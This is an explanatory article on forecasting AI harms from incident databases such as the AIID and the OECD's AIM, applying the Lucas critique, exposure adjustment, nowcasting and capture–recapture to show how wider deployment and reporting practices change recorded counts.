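# Forecasting AI risk from incident records when deployment changes the causes

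## What AI incident records contain and what a forecast asks of them

An AI incident record is a dated collection of reported harms or near-harms involving AI systems. Its entries may include fatal car crashes, wrongful arrests after a false facial recognition match, voice-cloning fraud and court filings that cite nonexistent cases. The people who keep these records mainly want to prevent the same failures from happening again, while others use them to anticipate future harms. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists evaluating safety measures and estimating risks for insurance policies among their uses.

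Suppose an incident record contains 20 cases from the past year in which lawyers filed documents with citations made up by one AI drafting tool, and the tool will soon be used for ten times as many filings. A court regulator, the lawyers' insurer and the tool's developer all need to know how many cases to expect. Multiplying by ten gives 200, but wider use can also change how carefully users check their drafts, whether the developer modifies the tool, how judges respond and how often journalists report the cases.

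### The main public records

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a US non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). Anyone may submit a report, most often a news article, and a human editor decides whether it describes a new incident or one already on file. The database depends on few people. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, of which 123 named contributors had sent 4,932. The leaderboard on the AIID's *About* page credits the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, more than half of the database.

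In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) count an event as an incident if an AI system played a part in it and a public source reports that it harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment. Their working test is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. Editors normally leave out forecasts, routine outages and errors that nobody relied on. An invented citation counts once a lawyer files it in court, but not if someone corrects the draft first. By 19 September 2026, the record numbers on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page had reached 1697. The number of incidents is close to this but not equal, because editors retire a record number when they merge duplicates.

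The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses software to select the entries in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Large language models then classify each AI-related event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. An incident has led to actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights or damage to property, while a hazard could plausibly lead to such harm.

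Two features of this process can distort a trend fitted to the series. An article that appears more than four days after an event is likely to enter as a separate event, so a lawsuit or a verdict may add to the count. AIID editors attach such articles to the original incident. The OECD also switched from older machine-learning techniques to language models in November 2024 and has been relabelling earlier entries since, so a jump in the series near that date may come from the change in software alone.

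The OECD's *AIM* page showed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026. When Mengesha and colleagues counted in the spring, AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so more than a third of the entries described harm that had not happened. One hazard from November 2026 is a warning by the head of Germany's employment agency that the country may lose around 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years. The AIID's rules would normally exclude a forecast like this.

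AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent public-interest repository that accepts submissions from the public. It covers controversies as well as incidents, and algorithms and automation as well as AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes its definition, which covers an event that becomes public and "causes or potentially causes harm". An undated beSpacific notice, *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*, puts its size at more than 1,000 entries, but that figure is probably well out of date.

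The MIT AI Incident Tracker, part of the MIT AI Risk Repository project, takes all its reports from the AIID and uses a language-model pipeline built by the company Arcola AI to label each incident by risk, cause and severity. According to its *How is AI harming us?* page, the tracker contains 1,600 incidents. A trend that appears in both the tracker and the AIID counts as only one piece of evidence, because the underlying reports are the same. The labels add some uncertainty. The tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot check against human experts that used only ten incidents, and the tracker team advises users to treat trends in the data as indicative.

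### How definitions change the count

In AIID Incident 8, Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) uses this as its example of a near harm, because the cars would have caused harm in different circumstances. The AIID therefore counts it as one incident. Under the OECD's definitions it would be a hazard, so an analyst who filters AIM for incidents would not see it. AIAAIC's definition would include it. The EU's AI Act requires reports of a "serious incident", which, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, means harm that has occurred, so a regulator relying on those reports would not count it.

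In a sample of 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database, the system caused harm in 41, 15 were near misses, and the available reports left 44 unclear. Dropping the near misses would remove at least 15 incidents, and up to 59 if all the unclear ones were also near misses.

The red-light case has a single record, though it involved more than one car. AIID editors can file a repeat as a "variant" of a known incident when the same system does similar harm for similar reasons, and they open a new record when merging the events would hide something important. Sometimes the grouping follows the news coverage. Incident 711, for example, is a single record about a US regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm,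 could be counted as one incident or as one per family. Sidhu and colleagues list how to treat repeats among the field's unsolved problems.

Mengesha and colleagues encountered the consequences when they searched both databases for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them.

| What the analyst counts | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
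| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 |
| Instances of harm within those AIID entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 |
| Separate individual cases among the AIM entries | 1 | 3 |

Depending on the row, the problem grew in a year by a factor of three, six, almost ten or thousands. The largest figure comes almost entirely from two AIID entries that describe a pattern rather than a single event. One of them is based on OpenAI's own statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. The 77 AIM entries fall to three cases once the analyst removes duplicates and general articles about the problem. A forecaster has to choose the unit of counting before fitting a model, because it affects the growth rate as much as the level.

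### The counting identity

Even with a fixed unit, a rising count can have several causes. Mengesha and colleagues name three things that raw counts mix together: how much people use AI systems, how often that use does harm, and how likely anyone is to report it. Written as an identity:

**recorded count = exposure × harm rate × recording share**

The recorded count is the number of incidents that enter a record in a given period. Exposure is the amount of use that could produce harm, such as miles driven, conversations held or filings drafted. The harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, whether or not anyone records them. The recording share is the fraction of harmful events that enter the record.

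The recording share is the least familiar of these and may be very small. According to Mengesha and colleagues, someone has to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system contributed to it, make a lasting record and pass it to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. Because losses at these six stages compound, an event with an even chance of passing each one would reach the database about once in 64 times. The odds are far better for a shocking chatbot answer that spreads on American social media, and far worse for a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English.

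The share also shifts when record-keepers change what they look for. The AIID added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, at least 15 of them about manipulated media in Kosovo. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that reports around an election there prompted a deliberate search of older local press coverage. He warns readers against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs.

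In the drafting-tool example, suppose that one in 10,000 of last year's million filings contained an invented citation, and that a fifth of those 100 filings reached the record, giving the 20 cases. All these figures are made up.

| Situation | Exposure (filings) | Harm rate | Recording share | Harmful filings | Recorded count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 100 | 20 |
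| Only use grows | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 1,000 | 200 |
| Fines make lawyers check more, and courts publicise more cases | 10 million | 1 in 20,000 | 40% | 500 | 200 |
| New users check less, and the press loses interest | 10 million | 1 in 5,000 | 10% | 2,000 | 200 |

The last three rows have the same recorded count, but the underlying harm differs by a factor of four. Real incident counts are ambiguous in the same way. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites yearly totals from the Stanford AI Index, an annual statistical review: 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The paper interprets the rise as a sign that deployment is moving faster than safety assurance. That may be true, but either more diligent reporting or growth in use at a constant harm rate would produce the same totals.

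The OECD notes on its AIM page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This share adjusts for how much journalists write about AI, not how much people use it, so it is not a rate of incidents per use. Atherton and McGregor ask researchers not to present AIID counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure. Finding such a measure usually requires data from outside the incident record.

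The identity is exact only when each entry represents a separate harmful event within the period under study. The 77 AIM entries for three cases would imply a recording share far above 100%, so duplicates must be removed first. Near misses should be included in both the harm rate and the count, or in neither. Event dates also need checking, since one record the AIID added in mid-2026 concerns an arrest in 2021.

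### Three forecasting questions

People who ask for "a forecast of AI incidents" may want any of three things.

People who use forecasts may want to know how many incidents a database will record. The count matters to whoever has to staff the database or a regulator's reporting desk. This forecast is the easiest to check because the database itself will show the count. The forecaster needs to predict only the product of the three factors. Someone who predicted 200 incidents for the drafting tool would be right in any of the last three rows of the table, without knowing which one had occurred.

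They may want to know how much harm will occur. The insurer's losses depend on exposure and the harm rate, so the recorded count helps predict them only if someone can estimate the share of harms that gets recorded. In the example, the number of harmful filings could be anywhere from 500 to 2,000.

They may also want to know what would happen under a different deployment rule, for instance if courts made every lawyer certify that a person had checked each citation. This requires comparing outcomes with and without the rule, but only one of these will be observed, and the existing cases all date from before the rule. The answer depends on how lawyers would behave once they had to certify. Confusing a question about recorded incidents with one about harm can reverse a policy judgement. If the rule also required courts to report every invented citation, the recorded count could rise while harm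 fell, and anyone who treated the count as a measure of harm would conclude that the rule had failed.

A regime is a period in which the rules, incentives and conditions that shape behaviour stay roughly the same. Adaptation is a change in what users, operators, attackers, developers or reporters do because their situation has changed, such as lawyers checking more after a colleague's fine, fraudsters taking up voice cloning once it is cheap, or an editor starting to read the Kosovan press. A reduced-form relation is a statistical relation fitted to past data without a model of the behaviour that produced it. For example, the Stanford totals grew by about 56% and then by about 55%, and another year at that pace would bring roughly 560 incidents in 2026. We can make this calculation without knowing why the totals rose, which is useful while the regime lasts. Once people adapt to a new regime,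 the old growth rate may no longer apply. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Timeline* page shows that the share of recorded incidents caused intentionally has risen every year since 2021, while the share caused by a system's lack of capability or robustness has fallen. Offenders finding new uses for better tools could explain this pattern, but so could a change in what contributors choose to submit. The gap in the evidence is clearer for the drafting tool, because most of the lawyers who will use it after the expansion have never used it before, and the 20 cases on file contain nothing about how carefully those lawyers check its output.

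## The Lucas critique applied to AI incidents

In the early 1970s, economists used statistical models of national economies to advise governments on taxes and inflation. Because the models forecast the next few quarters well, many economists also trusted them to predict the effects of untried policies. The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that good short-term forecasts did not justify this trust, because the models described how people had behaved under old policies and people would behave differently under new ones. Anyone who fits a relation to AI incidents from a period of limited use and then applies it to wide deployment faces the same problem.

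### Lucas's argument

Lucas began with the framework that most economic advisers then shared:

**y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))**

Here y(t) is the state of the economy in period t, for example output and unemployment. x(t) is the set of outside influences on it, including those a government sets, such as tax rates, and ε(t) is a random shock. Economists choose the form of the function F in advance and use past data to estimate θ, a list of numbers such as the share of extra income that households spend. To evaluate a policy, an adviser chooses a future path for x, keeps θ at its estimated value and computes the resulting path of y.

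The method works only if θ stays the same when the path of x changes. Lucas objected that the numbers in θ reflect people's decisions, which depend on what they expect. For example, a household spends more of a pay rise if it expects the higher pay to last. An adviser who keeps θ fixed while changing the policy assumes that people's expectations about policy stay the same whatever the government does.

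Lucas proposed describing policy as a rule, with settings λ:

**x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))**

**y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t))**

The settings λ might include how sharply a government cuts taxes when unemployment rises, and η(t) is the random part of policy. Changing λ changes x directly and also changes θ, because people adjust their decisions to the new rule. The adviser therefore has to estimate the function θ(λ), which describes how behaviour varies with the rule. Data from a single regime, during which λ hardly changes, give only one point on that function.

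In *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws* (1944), Haavelmo had already compared such fitted relations to the link between a car's throttle and its top speed. A driver can measure that link accurately on a flat, dry road, but it may fail as soon as any working part of the car changes. According to Heckman's *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* (1999), Marschak argued in 1953 that past relations are enough to forecast a policy already tried, once the analyst adjusts for other circumstances, but that forecasting a policy never tried before requires knowledge of the underlying structure.

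### The Phillips curve

The Phillips curve shows that, in past data, unemployment tended to be lower and output higher when inflation was higher. Some economists concluded that a government could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting permanently higher inflation. Ljungqvist (2018), in *Lucas Critique*, calls this a classic example of the fallacy.

In Lucas's model, each seller sees the price of its own goods rise but cannot tell at once whether other prices have risen too. If only its own price has gone up, producing more is worthwhile. If all prices have gone up, it gains nothing. The seller therefore attributes a share s of any unexpected price rise to its own market, where

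**s = τ² / (σ² + τ²)**

The variance τ² measures how much prices differ between markets, and σ² measures how far the general price level strays from what sellers expected. (Lucas writes this share as θ, the letter he also uses for the whole list of parameters.) If β is the extra output that sellers produce for each unit of price advantage they think they have, then across the whole economy

**output above trend = sβ × (actual inflation − expected inflation)**

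Suppose β is 1 and the two variances are equal, so s is 0.5, and suppose inflation has averaged 2% for years, so sellers expect 2%. A year of 4% inflation raises output to 1% above trend, and a year of zero inflation leaves it 1% below. An economist who plots these years finds a straight line where output above trend equals half of inflation, minus 1. The government then decides to run inflation at 4% permanently, expecting output to stay 1% above trend. Once sellers expect 4%, the line becomes half of inflation, minus 2, and output returns to trend. The economist measured the original line correctly, and more data from the years when sellers expected 2% would have confirmed it.

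The slope can also change. If the new policy makes inflation so erratic that σ² is three times τ², s falls to 0.25. Sellers respond half as strongly to price surprises because they have learned that most of them reflect changes in the general price level.

A more elaborate regression does not solve the problem. When inflation tends to persist from one year to the next, adding past inflation to the equation can improve its fit. In Lucas's model, the coefficients on inflation then add up to sβ(1 − ρ), where ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the persistence. This sum looks like evidence of a permanent trade-off between inflation and output, but a permanent rise in inflation still adds nothing to output. Lucas therefore considered it irrelevant that economists had tested for a permanent trade-off by running simulations on most of the major models.

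### A temporary tax credit

Lucas also examined the investment tax credit, which reduces the tax bill of firms that buy equipment. The economists Hall and Jorgenson had estimated its effect by assuming that firms regard every change in the credit as permanent. But a government that wants to steady the economy offers the credit temporarily, so that firms buy sooner.

A permanent credit makes a new machine cheaper, but it also lowers the machine's value next year, because other buyers can still get the same discount on a new one. If the credit is about to end, a firm that buys now gets the discount and owns a machine that will soon be worth its full price again. Lucas worked out the difference for a credit that switches on and off at random. If q is the chance that the government introduces the credit when it is off, k the chance that it continues the credit when it is on, r the annual cost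 of capital and δ the annual depreciation rate, the extra investment when the credit comes on is proportional to

**1 + r + (q − k)(1 − δ)**

Lucas took r = 0.14 and δ = 0.15 from Hall and Jorgenson's work.

| Credit | q | k | Value of the expression | Compared with the permanent credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely introduced, then permanent | near 0 | near 1 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Off for five years on average, then on for one | 0.2 | 0 | 1.31 | about 4.5 |
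| Introduced often, never kept | near 1 | near 0 | 1.99 | about 7 |

The discount is the same size in every row. Lucas assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and he expected more realistic delays to reduce the 4.5 somewhat. Even so, he thought the standard estimates might be several times too low. Advisers who relied on the Phillips curve, by contrast, had overestimated what the policy would achieve. A forecaster who knows that people will adapt therefore cannot tell from that alone whether the old relation gives too high or too low a figure.

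### Short-term forecasts and policy comparisons

Lucas wrote that his conclusion is "fundamental" for evaluating policy but "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting, so he did not claim that all forecasts from past data fail.

Lucas attributed the difference to how forecasters worked. They re-estimated their equations often and made little use of data from before 1947. When an equation had recently predicted too high, they lowered its intercept by the average error. In effect, they were tracking drifting parameters θ, which kept their next few forecasts accurate. But if θ drifts without limit, a model can have small errors over the next quarter and unlimited uncertainty about the long run, so a good short-term record is no evidence that it can compare policies.

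Some changes upset even short-term forecasts. Lucas's example is an income tax surcharge that the government announces as temporary. Households expect their incomes to recover, so they immediately spend a larger share of what they have left. Slow changes also matter when comparing policies. The fitted Phillips curves roughly predicted the first phase of the inflation of the time but missed the unfavourable shift in the curve that followed.

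For AI incidents, a trend line refitted every month may predict next quarter's recorded count well but be badly wrong after a tenfold expansion in use, or after a court rule that makes lawyers certify their citations. The size of the error depends on how much behaviour shifts. Lucas blamed such shifts for the instability of the economic models of the period, but Heckman describes the evidence that policy changes moved the models' parameters as "at best mixed".

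### Who adapts, and what counts as policy

In Lucas's examples, a government sets policy, and households and firms adapt to it. With AI systems, those who adapt are users, operators, attackers, developers and the people who report incidents. Anything that changes the conditions under which these people decide can count as a policy change. Lucas let his parameter λ govern "policy and other 'shocks'", so it may cover a price cut, the release of a better model, an employer's instruction to use that model, or a change in who bears the losses from mistakes.

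| Symbol | In the Phillips curve | For AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| y | Output | Harmful events, or the recorded count |
| x | Inflation | Amount of use and the system's error rate in a given month |
| λ | Average inflation and how much it varies | Who may use the system, what it costs, how reliable it usually is, who pays for errors |
| θ | Slope and intercept of the curve | Share of errors that get past a check, share of attacks that succeed, recording share |

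Wider deployment changes several entries in the λ row at once. When only a few companies let AI agents pay invoices, fraudsters have little reason to develop attacks on those agents, so the record shows hardly any cases. When thousands of companies do, the same attack may earn enough to justify months of work. The number of attacks per invoice then rises along with exposure, and the early record could not have shown that rise. The recording share may fall if journalists stop covering repeated cases of the same fraud.

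### An operator who checks fewer outputs

The following example is invented. A company uses an AI system to process insurance claims. The system makes an error in a share p of tasks, and staff check a share h of its outputs before they go out. A check always catches an error, and every error that nobody catches does harm, so the harm rate is p(1 − h). Checking costs the company (c/2)h² per task, which means that each further increase in the share costs more than the last. Each harmful error costs the company L. It chooses h to minimise

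**(c/2)h² + pL(1 − h)**

A small increase in h adds costs at the rate ch and saves losses at the rate pL. The total is lowest where these rates are equal, so h = pL/c, provided that this is at most 1.

Let L be $20 and c be $0.50. With an error rate of 2%, the company checks 80% of tasks. Out of 1,000 tasks, the system gets 20 wrong, staff catch 16 of these errors, and the other 4 do harm.

The developer then releases a version that makes 10 errors per 1,000 tasks, half the previous rate, and use grows from 1 million tasks a year to 10 million. A forecaster who assumes that staff still check 80% of outputs predicts 2 harmful errors per 1,000 tasks. But each check now finds half as many errors as before, so the company reduces the share it checks to 40%. Staff catch 4 of the 10 errors in every 1,000 tasks, and the other 6 do harm.

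| Situation | Tasks | Error rate | Share checked | Harms per 1,000 tasks | Total harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1 million | 2% | 80% | 4 | 4,000 |
| Forecast from the old harm rate | 10 million | 2% | 80% | 4 | 40,000 |
| Forecast with better model, same checking | 10 million | 1% | 80% | 2 | 20,000 |
| Outcome after the company adjusts | 10 million | 1% | 40% | 6 | 60,000 |

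The forecaster who accounted for the model's improvement did worse than the one who ignored it. The first expected harm to grow fivefold and the second expected tenfold, but it grew fifteenfold.

The decision makes sense for the company because its cost per task, counting both checks and losses, falls from $0.24 to $0.16. The cost would have been $0.20 if it had kept checking 80%. L includes only the company's own losses, so if its customers also bear losses, part of the saving comes at their expense. However, a better model does not always raise the harm rate. With these values of L and c, an error rate of 0.5% would return harm to its original level of 4 per 1,000 tasks, and a lower error rate would reduce it further.

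The example has the same structure as the Phillips curve. Suppose that before the upgrade the error rate varied between 1.8% and 2.2% from month to month, and the company noticed these changes too late to adjust its checks. Harm per 1,000 tasks would have varied between 3.6 and 4.4, staying at 0.2 times the error rate. A forecaster who fitted this relation to the first half of the period would have predicted the second half perfectly. But 0.2 is the unchecked share, 1 − h, and the company chose h to suit an error rate of about 2%. After the upgrade, the multiplier is 0.6. In Lucas's notation, the multiplier is θ and the usual error rate is part of λ.

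L and c did not change with the upgrade. Economists call them structural parameters, meaning quantities that a model assumes will stay fixed when the regime changes. A forecaster who knew L and c could have calculated the new checking share in advance, although they are much harder to estimate from real records than to specify in an example.

### Where the analogy is weaker

Few operators decide how much to check by solving a minimisation problem, and many follow habit, a contract or the number of staff available. Suppose the insurance company keeps the reviewers it already has, who can check 800,000 outputs a year. That was 80% of 1 million tasks but is only 8% of 10 million. With the improved model, harm rises to 9.2 per 1,000 tasks, or 92,000 in total, so the forecast of 20,000 is further off than before, even though nobody has optimised anything. If a contract required the company to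 check 80% of outputs whatever the volume, the same forecast would be right. The forecast's accuracy depends on whether the checking share responds to the change, and by how much.

Haavelmo's throttle makes the same point, since no part of a car has expectations. Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, show it with simple algebra, which carries over to incidents as follows. Let each month's fraud cases inspire copies, so that without any response next month's cases would be *a* times this month's. The developer blocks *k* accounts for every case, and each blocked account prevents *b* cases. An analyst who looks only at the monthly totals will find that

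**next month's cases = (a − bk) × this month's cases**

With a = 1.2, b = 0.5 and k = 0.8, the multiplier is 0.8 and cases fall by a fifth each month. If growth overwhelms the developer's staff and k drops to 0.4, the multiplier becomes 1 and cases stop falling, even though the fraudsters and the effect of a block haven't changed.

Chatelain and Ralf use this algebra to argue that Lucas overstated his case. They see the problem as estimating *a*, *b* and *k* separately, which is difficult but possible in principle, and they accuse him of declaring it impossible. This seems unfair, because the sentence they quote from him is about officials who decide case by case without following any rule. His proposal includes a rule by which policy responds to the state of the economy, and he calls forecasting with it "entirely operational". Still, their algebra supports his main conclusion with weaker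 assumptions than he made.

An analyst might also try to estimate how the parameters respond without modelling anyone's decisions. Bormetti and Corsi (2022), in *A Lucas Critique Compliant SVAR model with Observation-driven Time-varying Parameters*, interpret the last part of Lucas's paper as allowing this. In their model of monthly US inflation, economic activity and interest rates, past shocks drive the parameters. This approach is less promising for incident records, because they cover only a few years and their definitions and collection methods have changed during that time.

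Attackers pose a different problem because they learn by trial and error and copy each other's successes. A defence that works in January may fail by June even though no rule, price or model has changed, in which case θ changes while λ stays fixed. Lucas compared one settled regime with another and, as Heckman notes, did not analyse the period in between. Developers may release the next model before attackers have finished adapting to the last one, so the settled state that Lucas's method would predict may never occur.

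Developers also retrain their models, which can change the error rate even if no one else changes their behavior. Lucas treated technological change separately from adaptation and thought that its effects on production were probably well described by a random walk, a series of unpredictable steps up or down. A random walk fits AI less well because developers are trying to lower error rates. Some retraining is also a form of adaptation. A scheduled upgrade would have happened anyway, but a patch for a flaw that users have just reported is a response to incidents, and its timing depends on how many people report them.

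Lucas thought outsiders could forecast how people would respond to a policy change, but only if those people understood the change in roughly the same way as the forecaster. They need not understand it immediately, but nobody can predict how they will respond to a series of unexplained government decisions. He thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, to work out what firms had expected from the American tax credit of 1962, because the policy was so new to them. A court rule with a published starting date comes closer to meeting this condition than an unannounced model update, which operators may discover only after several bad outputs.

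### Goodhart's law and changes in the mix

People often mention the Lucas critique together with Goodhart's law. In its original form, the law holds that a pattern found in past data tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives the example of wedding ring sales, which may predict the number of births a year or so later. A government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would achieve little, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying.

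Goodhart's law overlaps with the Lucas critique, because Goodhart was also thinking of relations that depend on the policy in force. Steele considers Goodhart's version more pessimistic, since Lucas allows for useful forecasts if the analyst includes people's likely reactions. The law has since taken on a wider meaning. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses it for cases in which people optimize a metric meant to improve a system so heavily that further optimization is useless or harmful.

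In that sense, the insurance company is not an example of Goodhart's law. The old relation failed because the company had less reason to check, not because anyone was trying to reduce a number in an incident database. Goodhart's law would apply if a regulator fined developers according to their recorded incidents, and one developer responded by settling complaints privately on condition that the customers keep quiet. The count would fall but the harm would not, because the developer had changed only what was recorded. The regulator could look for a measure that developers cannot easily influence, such as hospital or court data, but a better measure of harm would not have shown the forecaster how much the insurance company was going to check.

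A harm rate can also change without anyone changing their behaviour, if the mix of users changes. Suppose that large firms made two thirds of the million filings in the earlier example of the court-filing tool, which had 100 invented citations, and that 1 in 20,000 of the firms' filings contained one. Lawyers working alone made the other third, and their rate was 1 in 5,000. If the total grows to 10 million filings, all the growth comes from lawyers working alone, and both groups behave as before, there will be about 1,900 bad filings, nearly twice the 1,000 that the old average implies.

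An analyst can correct for such a change in the mix by applying each group's own rate to its new number of filings. This requires no theory of behaviour as long as the rates within each group stay the same. Adaptation would change those rates, for example if large firms started checking less because the tool had improved. The correction also assumes that lawyers who adopt the tool later resemble the early adopters in their group. If the early adopters were enthusiasts who knew the tool's weaknesses, a rate of 1 in 5,000 is too low for later adopters.

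## Turning recorded counts into harm rates

Suppose an incident record grows from 100 entries one year to 300 the next, while people go from giving AI systems 1 million tasks a year to 10 million. The count has tripled, but entries per million tasks have fallen from 100 to 30. Whether AI use became more harmful still depends on the recording share, because the counting identity rearranges to

**harm rate = recorded count / (exposure × recording share)**

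| Situation | Recorded count | Tasks | Recording share | Harmful events | Harms per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 1 million | 10% | 1,000 | 1 |
| Second year, share falls to 5% | 300 | 10 million | 5% | 6,000 | 0.6 |
| Second year, share falls to 2% | 300 | 10 million | 2% | 15,000 | 1.5 |

If the new share were 3%, the harm rate would not have changed. An analyst who knows the exact count and number of tasks, but knows only that the new share is between 2% and 5%, cannot tell whether the rate rose or fell.

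Epidemiologists have a similar problem with disease reports, which arrive late, miss many cases and increase when a disease is in the news. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply epidemiologists' methods to AI incidents. They correct for late reports, then divide by exposure, then adjust for media attention. The correction for late reports comes first because a March crash has to be compared with March's mileage, even if it was recorded in August. The recording share still has to be estimated separately.

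### Late reports

Counts for recent months are too low because some incidents have not yet been reported. To correct for this, an analyst uses older incidents to estimate what fraction is usually reported within one month, two months and so on, then divides each recent count by the matching fraction. Epidemiologists call this nowcasting. It requires every entry to record both when the incident happened and when someone first reported it. If a fifth of incidents are reported within a month and the latest month has 4 entries, the estimate is 20. The estimate is fragile, since one more entry would raise it to 25.

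Delays differ greatly between kinds of incident. In the AI Incident Database, Abraham and colleagues found a mean delay of 170 days for driverless-car incidents. For deepfake incidents since 2021, the median delay was one day, and 97.7% surfaced within four months. Abraham and colleagues therefore corrected the last six months of driverless-car counts and the last four months of deepfake counts, and never multiplied a month's deepfake count by more than five. Mengesha and colleagues instead leave out the three most recent months, which is safer but loses the newest data.

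Counting incidents by the date they happened instead of the date they were reported can reverse a trend. When Abraham and colleagues counted driverless-car incidents by the date they happened, their regression showed a rise of about 44% every three years, whereas counting by report date had given a decline.

An analyst can check a nowcast by saving a copy of the database each month and later comparing the estimates with the final counts. If the estimates are consistently too high or consistently too low, the delays have changed. Before 2019, deepfake incidents often entered the database years late because contributors discovered them in retrospect. An analyst who applied those delays to today's reports would inflate recent counts many times over.

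### Exposure

The measure of exposure should cover the same systems, places and months as the count. Miles driven nearly meet this standard for cars, but for most AI systems nobody publishes anything as good. Mengesha and colleagues rank direct measurement first, then a combination of partial sources, then expert estimates. They advise giving no estimate if the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

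The estimate for chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm combines partial sources. OpenAI has said that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to all US chatbot users gives about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. OpenAI's figures also suggest that its default model responded badly in about 60% of these conversations until July 2025, and in about 8% by the end of that year. By these estimates, harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while the harm rate fell from 60% to 33%.

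The fall in the rate comes entirely from OpenAI's figures on its own models, which Mengesha and colleagues extended to every other company's chatbots. After allowing for errors in the inputs, they gave a 59% probability that the harm rate falls as use grows, 10% that it rises and 32% that the trend can't be clearly classified. They found the same pattern for US driverless cars, which had more crashes in total but fewer per mile.

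In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried several measures of exposure for the insurance industry. Between 2023 and 2025, entries in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled, while businesses' spending on access to the leading AI models grew 25-fold. Incidents per dollar therefore fell to 8.7% of their earlier level. OpenAI's content-moderation reports and actions grew almost as fast as ChatGPT messages between 2024 and 2025, so reports and actions per message fell only to 87.5%. Part of the gap between the two ratios may come from OpenAI's detection effort, since a company that looks harder for violations finds more of them.

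Each of these measures has a known flaw. Spending leaves out models that companies run themselves, and a dollar buys more use as prices fall. Monthly user numbers don't measure how much each person uses AI. Counts of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, are inflated because newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Trout and colleagues combined the measures, then recalculated the result with one or two left out at a time. Recorded incidents grew more slowly than use in 44 of 45 versions, which is good evidence that recorded incidents per unit of use fell.

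The drop in database entries per dollar is weaker evidence about harm. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting has grown as AI has become routine. If the share of incidents that get recorded had fallen by a factor of about 11, that would explain the whole drop with no change in harm per dollar.

An exposure correction has failed if the direction of the trend depends on which reasonable measure of use the analyst picks. It has also failed if the count includes events from use that the measure leaves out, as when an analyst divides crashes in Arizona by miles driven in California.

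### Media attention

Journalists write more about AI harms when the public is already interested, so a wave of attention can raise the count by itself. To estimate this effect for deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used monthly Google searches for the word "deepfake" in a regression:

**log(expected incidents) = a + b₁t + b₂t² + b₃ × search index + log(exposure)**

Here t is time, and the squared term allows growth to speed up or slow down. Exposure has no coefficient, so doubling it doubles the expected count. In the fitted equation, a rise of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more incidents. The p-value was 0.121, so the data are also compatible with no effect.

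Attention also responds to harm. The fake images of Taylor Swift in January 2024 were a serious incident, and they increased searches. A correction that removes all variation correlated with searches will therefore remove some real harm. An analyst also cannot use a search index to detect when journalists have lost interest in a familiar kind of fraud.

For cars, Abraham and colleagues did not correct for media coverage, because they judged spikes in coverage to be short-lived. One case in their own data gives some reason to doubt that choice. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions in California dropped from six to eight a month to almost none, but the media-based series rose in the following months because coverage increased. The clearest sign that attention is driving the count is when it diverges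 like this from an independent record. Without such a record, the analyst can at least run the regression with and without the search index, and distrust any trend that appears in only one version.

### The recording share

The best way to estimate the recording share is to compare the record with a fuller one. US aviation has done this for collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that 91% of these collisions are reported to the Federal Aviation Administration, which draws on more than ten reporting systems.

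Where no fuller record exists, two incomplete lists can sometimes stand in for it. The method, called capture–recapture, comes from counting wild animals. If list A has 60 events, list B has 40 and 20 appear on both, then A caught half of the events on B. Assuming that A also caught half of all events, the total is

**60 × 40 / 20 = 120**

The two lists together hold 80 different events, or 67% of the total.

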